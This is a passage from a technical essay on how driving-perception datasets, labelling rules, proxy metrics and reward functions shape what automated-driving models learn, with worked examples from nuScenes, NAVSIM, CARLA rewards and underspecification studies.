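The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists how the 23 classes became ten for a public detection contest. The dataset's creators merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became pedestrians. Wheelchairs, strollers, personal mobility devices, animals, debris and ambulances became "void". Each scene has about 40 labelled frames, so even 200 wheelchairs, each in view for an entire scene, would have produced only about 8,000 annotations, too few to keep the class.

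This choice affects how the detector is trained and scored. An annotator draws a box around a wheelchair, and the conversion to ten classes removes it. Unless the team masks that part of the scene, training treats it as background and penalises the model for reporting a pedestrian there. The detector may still report some wheelchair users as pedestrians because they resemble other people, but its training has discouraged this. The contest score won't reveal the problem because the test data use the same ten classes, so a detector loses no points for ignoring every wheelchair and may have false alarms counted against it if it reports them as pedestrians.

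*Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset of lidar recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors, avoids this omission by giving personal mobility devices their own class. But children, wheelchair users and scooter riders are generally scarce in public driving data, so a rule that drops rare classes will tend to exclude these groups each time it is applied.

Bicycles in nuScenes show how much such choices can change a measured result. Annotators did not label the individual bicycles in bike racks. The dataset's makers therefore deleted the lidar points inside racks before training the lidar detector PointPillars, which would otherwise have learned that racked bicycles are background. The detector still scored an average precision of only about 1% for bicycles. When the makers counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, the same detector scored 30%. They think the other bicycles were mostly parked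 and half hidden. The 30% score is probably the better guide to how useful the detector would be to a planner. A requirement for bicycle detection therefore has to state which bicycles count.

### How companies write the rules

Carmakers rarely publish their labelling instructions, so the best evidence about them comes from interviews. In late 2021 and early 2022, a Swedish research team held seven group interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and a labelling company. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports the findings on requirements, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports those on data and suppliers. Since both papers draw on the same interviews, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

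The interviewees could often work out roughly how accurate a perception system had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be. One explained that the required precision depends on how the software works, so the requirement passes to the developers, who translate it again, and "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another described annotators who had to record whether each vehicle was in the car's own lane, though nobody knew which lane that was during a lane change. Heyn and colleagues trace such problems to a lack of good measures of data quality, unclear definitions of a good label, and contracts better suited to buying parts than to developing data jointly.

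A later set of interviews, with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, suggests that little had changed by 2025. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies keep guidelines under version control, but that the rules often emerge ad hoc as the data come in. Some teams were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, a question that nuScenes settles with one line in a table. One interviewee thought it contradictory to want guidelines that are both concise and complete. Another, at a labelling company, objected to giving annotators 140 pages to read (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*). Annotators also often did not know what their labels were for, which makes it hard to judge cases the guidelines don't cover.

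Labelling rules also change after labelling has begun. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about the consequences. They define requirements debt as the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements, which will take more effort to fix later. For example, when a carmaker fits a new lidar with a longer range, pedestrians who previously had no lidar points, and so no labels, now have both. If nobody updates the written requirement and relabels the old recordings, the training set contains two definitions of which pedestrians the system should detect, and a tester may be using a different one from either.

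Saeeda and Abraham describe one form of this, semantic drift, in which the documented requirement no longer matches what the system does. Their interviewees attributed it to frequent retraining, new prediction features and tests that differ between countries. The mechanism is plausible, but interviews are poor evidence of how common a problem is, and the study does not measure how much debt any company has or connect that debt to a failure on the road.

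### When the labels are wrong

The same limit applies to label errors. Saeeda and colleagues identify 18 recurring types, including wrong classes, badly placed boxes and disagreement between annotators. They kept the types that interviewees mentioned most often, which reflects what experts remember rather than how often annotators make each mistake, so the list could be missing a rare but dangerous error.

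Even a small error rate in the labels matters when the targets are as strict as in the lane-centring case study, which required precision above 0.995. Suppose annotators miss 1% of the lane markings in the test data. A perfect detector reports those markings anyway, and the test counts them as false alarms. Its measured precision is 0.99, so it fails. The labels have to be more accurate than the model they test, yet one interviewee described a labelling contract that required 95% accuracy.

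In training, the pattern of labelling errors matters more than their rate. If annotators miss one pedestrian in 20 at random, similar pedestrians with correct labels outnumber the mistakes, and the model will probably still learn to detect them all. If annotators consistently miss people in dark coats at night, the model learns to miss those people too. Practitioners who reviewed the list of 18 errors considered systematic mislabelling among the most damaging. One interviewee cited red cars that annotators had consistently mislabelled.

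Results from nuScenes suggest that poor labels may distort some measurements. Compared with the whole validation set, average precision at night was 55% and 58% lower for two camera-based detectors and 36% lower for the lidar detector. Lidar provides its own light, so darkness alone should hardly affect it. The nuScenes paper notes that night scenes contain few objects and that badly visible objects are harder to label. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees chose to check rainy nights because annotators might be less accurate then. Part of the 36% drop could therefore come from errors in the labels rather than in the detector. A team could test this by having several people label the same night frames independently and measuring how often they disagree.

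Fong and colleagues report that Scale AI's quality checks on nuScenes were undocumented. The nuScenes team then checked every object track by hand and found several missing labels by watching videos of the scenes. Most datasets are checked less carefully, but these checks still produced no error rate to cite in a safety case.

### Dividing conditions into slices

Accurate labels help only in the situations that the data contain. To check which situations are covered, teams divide their data into slices, such as night scenes or scenes with children, and count the examples in each. Teams must choose how to divide the data. One person interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues asked whether to divide pictures of children by the size of the bounding box or by the conditions around them, and how to tell when the data contained "enough variety of children".

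The number of combined slices quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten conditions with five values each, such as five kinds of weather and five levels of light, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Recording each for 20 seconds, the length of a nuScenes scene, would take about six years of continuous driving, even with no time spent waiting for a combination to occur.

Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. A single test case covers 45 of these combinations, one from each pair, and a well-chosen set of 50 cases can cover them all.

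Fifty cases that cover every pair of values still miss most three-way combinations. There are 15,000 of these, since there are 120 ways to choose three conditions and 125 combinations of values for each choice. Each case contains 120 of them, so fifty cases cover at most 6,000, and at least 60% never occur. The set might include rain at night, a cyclist at night and a cyclist in rain, but no cyclist on a rainy night. Pairwise coverage also suits conventional software better than learned components, because one run through a branch of code often exposes a fault there, whereas a detector that succeeds on one image of a rainy night may fail on the next.

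Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply this kind of division to faults in a car's camera. They list 22 factors, such as a scratched lens or an unstable power supply, and give each two or three states. They combine the states within each of five groups (manufacturing variation, ageing, use, environment and interaction with the rest of the car), producing grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Each row becomes a requirement, for example that the detector must find pedestrians from 50 metres with a lightly scratched lens and no other fault from that group.

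The five grids contain 252 rows, which a team could plausibly work through. Combining all five would give more than 80 million rows. Rules about which faults occur together removed only 36 rows. Keeping the groups separate makes the method practical but misses interactions between them. A scratched lens is in the use group and an overexposed sensor is in the environment group, so no row covers a scratched lens facing a low sun, when scratches scatter the most light. The paper does not test the method, and it leaves choosing the most critical rows to future work.

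### Choosing slices by risk

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026), written at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, starts from that choice. Its protocol, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), gives each slice a weight that rises with how severe a missed hazard would be, how often the situation arises, how hard it is to detect and how likely people are to trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of its slices' weights, and engineers examine the highest-scoring images first. A language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, suggested slices for pedestrian detection in German cities, and engineers kept those that software could tag with little effort. They dropped a slice for pedestrian crossings because no simple signal identified it reliably.

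Hüger applied the protocol to 1,000 camera frames and selected 200:

| Slice | How software tags it | Weight | Share of all frames | Share of selected frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to or behind a vehicle | Detected boxes close together or overlapping | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
| Night | Low brightness | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant person | Small detected box | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
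| Glare | Bright pixels and high contrast | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | Number of people detected | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | Low sharpness | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |

A small off-the-shelf detector missed at least one pedestrian in a risky situation in 98.5% of the selected frames, compared with 34% of 200 random frames. The gap is largely due to how failures were counted. A failure counts only if the frame belongs to a slice, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belong to none, so random selection could average at most about 37%. The detector failed in nearly every frame that could count, so almost any method that picked frames from the slices would have scored well.

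A more serious weakness of the tagging is that half of the slices depend on boxes from the detector itself. A frame in which it detected nobody can therefore qualify only through darkness, glare or blur, although such frames may be the worst failures. The detector missed 95.5% of labelled pedestrians in the random frames and 87.3% in the supposedly harder selection. Hüger attributes the lower rate partly to the selection containing more frames with at least one detection. A second detector, or lidar, would be a better source of tags.

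The protocol's most useful part is probably its rule that a team must report which risky slices have too little evidence. Here the pool contained two night frames and three with glare, so readers of the report would at least know that the results provide almost no evidence about driving at night. Glare also had a lower weight partly because it was rare in the pool, but if the aim is to discover gaps, rarity should raise the weight.

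### The long tail

Night scenes are easy to collect once a team notices they are missing. Many other situations are rare individually but common as a group, a pattern known as a long tail. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation that each occur once in 100,000 kilometres, 10,000 kinds that each occur once in a million, and 100,000 kinds that each occur once in ten million. A car would meet something from each group about once every 100 kilometres. A million kilometres of recordings would contain nearly all of the first group, about 63% of the second and less than 10% of the third. Ten times as much data would contain nearly all of the second group and about 63% of the third, but it would still miss most situations that are ten times rarer than those in the third.

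Teams can do better by choosing what to label. For nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, Fong and colleagues describe selecting about three-quarters of the 93,000 images because a detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes and bad conditions. They sampled the rest uniformly to keep the set representative. The uniform sample can also include images where the detector is confidently wrong, such as when it misses a person lying in the road. Selecting by uncertainty alone would overlook those images.

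Simulation can produce rare situations cheaply, with exact labels, and Heyn and colleagues' interviewees valued it for cases they could not stage. But a simulated moose has to look and move like a real one, and teams have few recordings of moose to check it against. Habibullah and colleagues found this problem was worst for dangerous situations, where simulation is most needed. Simulation is therefore more useful for varying rare situations that teams already know about than for discovering new ones.

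### Whether enough data could replace a written specification

Some engineers would let data replace the written specification entirely. One interviewee told Habibullah and colleagues that requirements could never capture how an automated vehicle should behave. Much of the evidence above seems to support this view. Written rules produced the wheelchair gap, and more data might have closed it by taking the class past 10,000 annotations. An end-to-end model that imitates human drivers needs no classes, so if drivers slow down for wheelchair users, the model can learn to do the same without anyone defining a wheelchair.

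The main objection is that data contain many regularities and do not show which ones the designers intended. Most of the German motorway drivers in the earlier study broke at least one traffic rule, so a model that imitates them will also speed and follow too closely. A team that removes those recordings has to define "too close", and so ends up writing the rule anyway, as a filter. A model can also learn patterns that nobody noticed, as a later section describes. More varied data will remove some of these accidental patterns, but only a person with an idea of the intended behaviour can judge which ones should be removed.

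Other decisions, such as whether a car's box includes its mirrors, are conventions that no number of recordings can settle. Testing also needs a standard for judging results, even when training does not. More data can therefore shorten the written specification considerably but not eliminate it. The interviewee who rejected requirements seems to have held a similar view, since they expected to start with a rough set and learn through road tests "exactly how we want to behave". A team that works this way still writes a specification, only later, and it has to record each discovery and apply it to the old labels to avoid the debt that Saeeda and Abraham describe.

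## Choosing what the training optimises

Labels give the training algorithm a right answer for each example, but they don't determine how much worse one wrong answer is than another. Failing to detect a child is worse than overestimating a van's width by ten centimetres. Designers have to express that judgement as a number, because training can only make a number larger or smaller. The usual choices are agreement with the labels for perception, distance from a human driver's path for imitation, and a hand-written reward for reinforcement learning. These are all proxy objectives, which generally improve as the driving improves, but any of them can improve while the driving gets worse.

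### Two detectors with the same score

Engineers usually compare detectors by average precision (AP). A detector attaches a confidence to everything it reports, and engineers choose the level below which the software ignores a report. Lowering that level usually raises recall and lowers precision. If p(r) is the precision at recall r, then

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Engineers calculate it for each class of object and average the results. Average precision changes in jumps, so training minimises a smoother loss that compares the same boxes, and teams then use average precision to decide which trained model to keep.

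Suppose a test contains ten cars and ten pedestrians, and neither of two detectors raises a false alarm. Detector A finds every pedestrian but misses two cars parked 60 metres away in a side street. Detector B finds every car but misses two pedestrians crossing directly ahead. Detector A's precision for cars is 1 at every recall up to 0.8, the highest it reaches, so its average precision is 0.8 for cars and 1 for pedestrians. Detector B's is 1 for cars and 0.8 for pedestrians. Both detectors have a mean score of 0.9, although only Detector B's misses are likely to kill someone.

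Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimated how many perception errors matter to the driving. For each missed object, they calculated the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it. For each false detection, they calculated how much speed the car would have lost by braking for it. One false detection that persisted for 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. The share depends on those thresholds, but fixing errors that hardly affect the car could still improve a detector's average precision considerably.

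One remedy is to let a planner decide which errors count. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on nuScenes to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the two predictions:

PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | true objects) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | detected objects) ).

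Here x_{t+Δ} is the car's position Δ seconds ahead, and D_KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector scores zero. The prediction changes a lot if the detector misses a car braking just ahead, but barely changes if it misses a distant parked car.

Philion and colleagues then showed online workers pairs of faulty detections for 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes detection score ranked the pair in opposite orders. The nuScenes score gives half its weight to average precision and half to how accurately the detector measures the objects it finds. Of the workers' 730 answers, 79% matched PKL's ranking. This is decent evidence that PKL matches what looks dangerous to people, though some workers' comments suggest that they had not understood the task.

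A planner-based score also reflects the planner's faults. If the planner ignores people away from crossings, a detector would lose no points for missing them. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

Whether any of these scores predicts driving is an empirical question, and Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested it directly. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. They then drove all 16 along 36 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with the same planner each time. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each score and the results:

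| Score calculated on recordings | With overall driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Shift in the end of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The planner-based measures in the last two rows did worse than plain average precision. They are simpler than PKL, which Schreier and colleagues did not test. With 16 detectors, the differences in the first column are also too small to mean much. Still, the result is a good argument for using average precision. It takes about four minutes to calculate, whereas driving one detector through the simulator takes three days, and it separates good detectors from bad ones fairly well.

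Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955. It also lowered the correlation with the overall driving score, because the weighting favours detectors that make the car drive defensively and complete less of its route. The best proxy therefore depends on how much progress the designers intend the car to give up to avoid a collision.

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give less reason to trust average precision, which had a correlation of only 0.70 with the collision rate in their simulations. They proposed a score that also penalises a detector for placing an object too far away or leaving part of its near side uncovered, and its correlation was 0.93. They also trained with a loss that gives more weight to the part of an object closest to the car, which cut the collision rate of SparseDrive,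 an end-to-end model, by nearly 30%. They were testing their own measure, so an independent comparison would be useful.

If a team keeps using average precision, it is a sign of trouble when the score rises after retraining but the errors that would demand hard braking don't become less common. The team can count those errors separately, as Kaul and colleagues do, using only recordings and labels.

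### Distance from the human's path

Imitation learning takes its standard directly from human driving, but designers must still choose a loss to measure how far the model departs from it. For a model that outputs a path, the loss is often the average distance between points on that path and the corresponding points on the human's path.

Suppose a driver passes a parked van with 50 centimetres to spare, and the recording gives the car's position at six points over the next three seconds. One model moves into the empty lane on the other side, so its points lie 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5 metres from the driver's. Another stays close to the driver's path but drifts towards the van, with errors of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0 metres. If the loss is the average of these distances, it is 2.5 metres for the safe lane change and only 0.2 metres for the drift, which scrapes the van.

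Averaging over many drivers can make this worse. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared distance from theirs goes straight through the obstacle. Many newer models avoid this by producing several candidate paths, but this requires a way to choose among them.

The usual way to test such a model is open-loop: it receives recorded sensor data, and engineers measure how far its path is from the recorded one. In closed-loop testing the model's output moves a simulated vehicle, which changes what the model receives next. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners both ways on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and other vehicles react to the car in the closed-loop test:

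| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Small learned network | 86 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned corrections | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | Recording | 100 | 80 |

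The Intelligent Driver Model dates from 2000. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the acceleration by one formula,

dv/dt = a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²),

which speeds the car up towards a target v₀ unless the gap s to the vehicle in front shrinks towards a safety margin s*. It beat every learned planner in the closed-loop test. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although its only inputs were the centreline of the lane and the car's own recent motion. It received nothing about other vehicles.

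In one scene, the rule-based planner drove safely but got a very poor open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated until the car left the road (the next section explains how).

PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that the open-loop score can measure something other than driving. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of each planned path to steer the car. PDM-Hybrid takes those two seconds from PDM-Closed and uses a learned network to correct the rest. This doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, while the car drove exactly as it did under PDM-Closed. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 but the closed-loop score fell to 58.

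The table doesn't show that rules beat learning on real roads, because all the planners had perfect knowledge of the objects around them and the PDM planners never change lanes. PDM-Closed also chooses among 15 candidate paths using a formula much like the benchmark's, so its score of 92 comes partly from optimising for the test. The closed-loop score is still a proxy for good driving, though a better one than distance from the human's path.

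### Driving well on paper without cameras

Dauner and colleagues studied planners that receive a ready-made list of objects. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that end-to-end models, which are supposed to work from camera images, did no better than a small network that received no images. An earlier model, AD-MLP, had done very well on nuScenes using only the car's own motion and past path. Li and colleagues removed the past path, in case it revealed the answer, and trained their network on the car's speed, acceleration, heading and route command. Its paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human's, compared with 0.46 metres for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, two leading models with cameras. Collision rates were about equal.

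Part of the explanation is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually right, so the training objective did little to reward using the cameras. Li and colleagues also replaced all of VAD's camera images with blanks. It could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed value it received, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 metres.

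They then counted how often the planned paths crossed the edge of the road, which the standard measures ignored. The network without cameras did so in 2.9% of cases, against 1.6% for UniAD. An optional step in UniAD, which adjusts the planned path to avoid other road users, cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb crossings from 1.7% to 7.8%, because it had no term for staying on the road. Kerb crossings are also an incomplete measure, since VAD crossed fewer kerbs than usual when it was given a speed of zero and planned to stay almost still.

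There is still a good case for imitation. Every recorded drive already shows what the human driver did, so the training data are cheap, and human paths contain habits that nobody has managed to write down, such as giving a wobbling cyclist extra room. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, cite work at Waymo which found that within one family of models, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as data and computing power grow. The relationship does not hold between different designs. A team can therefore trust the loss somewhat when scaling up one model, but much less when choosing between two. If the score barely changes when the cameras are blank, it is measuring something other than how the model responds to the road.

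### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Researchers have partly replaced distance from the human's path with scores that check the planned path for safety. The most widely used comes from a benchmark called NAVSIM, which takes a planned path of four seconds and checks it against recorded traffic. Its score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

NC is zero if the car causes a collision, and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area. TTC rewards keeping enough time before a possible collision, EP rewards progress and C rewards comfort. Each term is at most 1, and papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

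Wang and colleagues, at Bosch, collected published results for models that had also driven in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human's path and the closed-loop score over seven models, but the values in their table give about −0.14. With either figure, distance is almost no help in judging which model drives better. PDMS had a much stronger correlation with the closed-loop score, 0.90, though over only eight models.

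The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third of eight models on PDMS and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Caution may be part of the explanation but is probably not all of it, because SafeDrive scored higher for progress on NAVSIM than two models that beat it in the closed-loop test.

By May 2026 the best models in one comparison scored almost 90 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, but completed only about 70% of the routes without any infraction. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A model that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, which is higher than the 40 given to a model that stops safely after 40% of the route.

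Waymo took another approach in *WOD-E2E* (2025), a set of 4,021 recorded segments of rare situations. People rated several possible paths for each, and a model scores well when its path is close to a highly rated one. A safe alternative no longer counts as an error, as long as it was among the paths people rated.

### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

A reward function lets engineers directly penalise collisions and reward progress, but they must also decide how large each penalty and reward should be. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications and examined ten in depth. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for three simple outcomes: a car stays parked, drives well until it crashes halfway, or reaches its destination.

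One of the nine came from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. Its reward is

r = Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo,

where Δd is progress in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car is on the pavement or in the opposite lane. For a route of one kilometre and a speed of 60 km/h, the totals are:

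- **Parked:** 0.
- **Crash halfway, in the opposite lane:** 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501.
- **Arrival:** 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

Under the reward, certain destruction of the car scores higher than leaving it parked. Seven of the nine rewards had this fault, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where it hardly matters.

The other two rewards ranked the outcomes correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they tolerated. One, for crossing a junction, gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for success. If p is the chance of success at which trying and waiting are equally good, then

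−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 0.835.

Under this reward function, crossing has a higher expected reward than not crossing as long as the car succeeds about five times in six. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would be acceptable for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does.

All these rewards rank a safe arrival highest, so a model that learned to avoid every crash would still earn the most. They fail when the model can't avoid every crash and has to weigh risk against progress, as when driving in fog. The numbers are also hard to correct. If the designers of the CARLA reward would rather leave the car parked than accept more than one crash per 100,000 kilometres, they would have to set the crash penalty at about 100 million points. A model early in training, which crashes constantly, would learn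 from such a penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves.

Designers often add rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, and 13 of the 19 publications clearly did so. One penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from someone behaving erratically at the kerb. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the model drove acceptably. Such tuning can fit the reward to one algorithm and one set of test roads, with unknown effects elsewhere. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that reward design was still getting too little attention.

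Models exploit such rewards. In a well-known case from reinforcement learning, an agent circles endlessly to collect points for progress and never arrives. Knox and colleagues found nothing so blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had removed it, but they did find a milder case in the racing game. The reward favoured the middle of the track, so the cars did not take the fastest line. They recommend checking a suspicious habit by calculating the reward for a recorded drive and for the same drive with only the habit removed. If the original scores higher, the reward is encouraging the habit.

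### Training large driving models on scores and preferences

Developers now train most large driving models by imitation first, then refine them with reinforcement learning or preferences. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmark scores such as PDMS commonly serve as the reward. PDMS passes the first of Knox and colleagues' tests, because a crash scores 0 and a car that stays still without endangering anyone scores 7/12, or about 0.58.

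PDMS handles risk less well. A car that is perfect except for a progress score of 0.8 scores 11/12. A car with full progress scores 1 when it doesn't crash and 0 when it does, so its average score matches the slower car's if it crashes in one scene out of twelve. Since each scene lasts four seconds, the formula treats a modest gain in progress as worth a crash every 48 seconds. Developers who use PDMS to compare models that almost never crash may never notice this, but a training algorithm searches for such trades.

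*GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark published in November, found that reinforcement learning raised PDMS by 4.1 to 4.8 points in three versions of the ReCogDrive model. It also tested seven models with their camera images replaced by plain grey. All seven lost more points from this after reinforcement learning than before, so the reward had made them rely more on their cameras, a clear advantage over the imitation loss that Li and colleagues studied.

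The side effects were smaller but in the direction expected from the formula. After reinforcement learning, a model that had already learned to cope with degraded images lost 0.46 more points on them. With blurred images, it made more progress but kept a smaller safety margin, gaining 0.29 points for progress while losing 0.58 for time to collision and 0.28 for collisions it caused.

The choice of reward can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *HAD* (2026) trained the same model with different rewards and scored the results with an extended version of PDMS. Rewarding closeness to the human's path gave a score of 62.6, and rewarding PDMS gave 87.8. Much of the difference came from how well successive plans agreed. On this measure, the model rewarded for closeness scored 3.9 out of 100, and the model rewarded for PDMS scored 84.5. The comparison favours PDMS because the test used largely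 the same formula as the reward.

Some qualities are hard to put in a formula at all, such as whether a car yields at the right moment. *DriveReward* (2026) adds scores from a trained model for obeying route commands and traffic law. Preference training needs only a judgement of which of two paths is better. In the common method, direct preference optimisation, the loss for a preferred path y_w and a rejected path y_l is

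−log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y_w|o) / π_ref(y_w|o)) − log(π_θ(y_l|o) / π_ref(y_l|o)) ] ),

where o is what the sensors recorded, π_θ(y|o) is the probability that the model gives to path y, and π_ref is the same probability before this training. σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred path more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than it originally did.

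People find it much easier to compare two paths than to assign a numerical score to a crash, but the judgements used in training often come from other sources. Yang and colleagues describe systems that build their pairs from rule-based safety scores, a vision-language model's outputs, or moments when a human took over the wheel. Takeovers are direct evidence of what people dislike. Pairs based on a safety score reflect only that score's priorities, including its gaps.

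A training algorithm can exploit loopholes even when its reward is based on human ratings. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Waymo's ratings as a reward and identifies two such loopholes. The official score checks the path only at three and five seconds, so a model could swerve in between without losing points. It also counts only the best match among up to three rated paths, so a model could learn to aim for whichever is easiest to match. The paper's version of the score checks the path every second and combines the ratings with fixed weights that the model can't influence.

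Designers can find some loopholes in a reward in advance by asking how a car could score well while driving badly. For the others, the most useful warning is that a measure left out of the reward, such as kerb crossings or performance on blurred images, gets worse as the reward rises. Adding that measure to the reward may improve the driving, but the team then needs a different one to watch.

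## Finding out what the model has learned

Even if a team's recordings cover the operational design domain, its labels are correct, and its training objective ranks good driving above bad, training checks the model only on recorded examples. If two rules give the same answers on all those examples, nothing in training favours the one the designers intended, and the difference appears only when the car meets a situation where the rules disagree.

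A standard roadworks site in the CARLA simulator, for example, has a large warning sign and a row of cones, and the car must change lanes to pass it. A model could get past every standard site by learning any one of three rules: change lanes when something blocks the lane, when there is a warning sign, or when there are cones.

### Many models that fit the same data

One training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

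In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) removed parts of CARLA's roadworks to see which rule various models had learned. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, scored 33 out of 100 at the intact sites and 0 without the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives every object's true position from the simulator, scored 100 at the intact sites and 0 when only the sign remained. TransFuser++ apparently depended on the sign and PlanT 2.0 on the cones. The models differ in design and inputs, so the comparison doesn't show that a single training procedure would produce both rules.

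A cleaner test is to train one design several times and change only the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values, among other things. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, trained each of their designs with three seeds and tested the resulting models in two simulated towns excluded from training. TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, had an average driving score of 39, with a standard deviation of 9 between seeds. A variant completed 56% of its routes on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, and some of it is probably noise in the test drives. Even so, a team that trains TransFuser once and scores 48, one standard deviation above the average, may just have been lucky.

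Jaeger and colleagues also found a situation in which the data did not settle how fast the car should drive. Their simulated expert drove at 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h. When a car approaches a green light, the light may or may not change, so the recordings contain both driving on and stopping. TransFuser has to output a single plan, and the speed in that plan depends on the training run. It produced speeds across the whole range, and so slowed down when the outcome was uncertain. When the researchers made the network choose the most likely of the four speeds instead, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the four speeds, weighted by their probabilities, brought the rate down to 0.83. Nobody had specified the slowing, but it prevented collisions, so a team should check what an unintended behaviour does before removing it.

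Retrained models can also reveal gaps in the data. A team can run several of them on new, unlabelled recordings and look for scenes where their paths diverge, because training did not determine which path to take there. This won't reveal a wrong rule that all the models share.

### Cues that usually accompany the right answer

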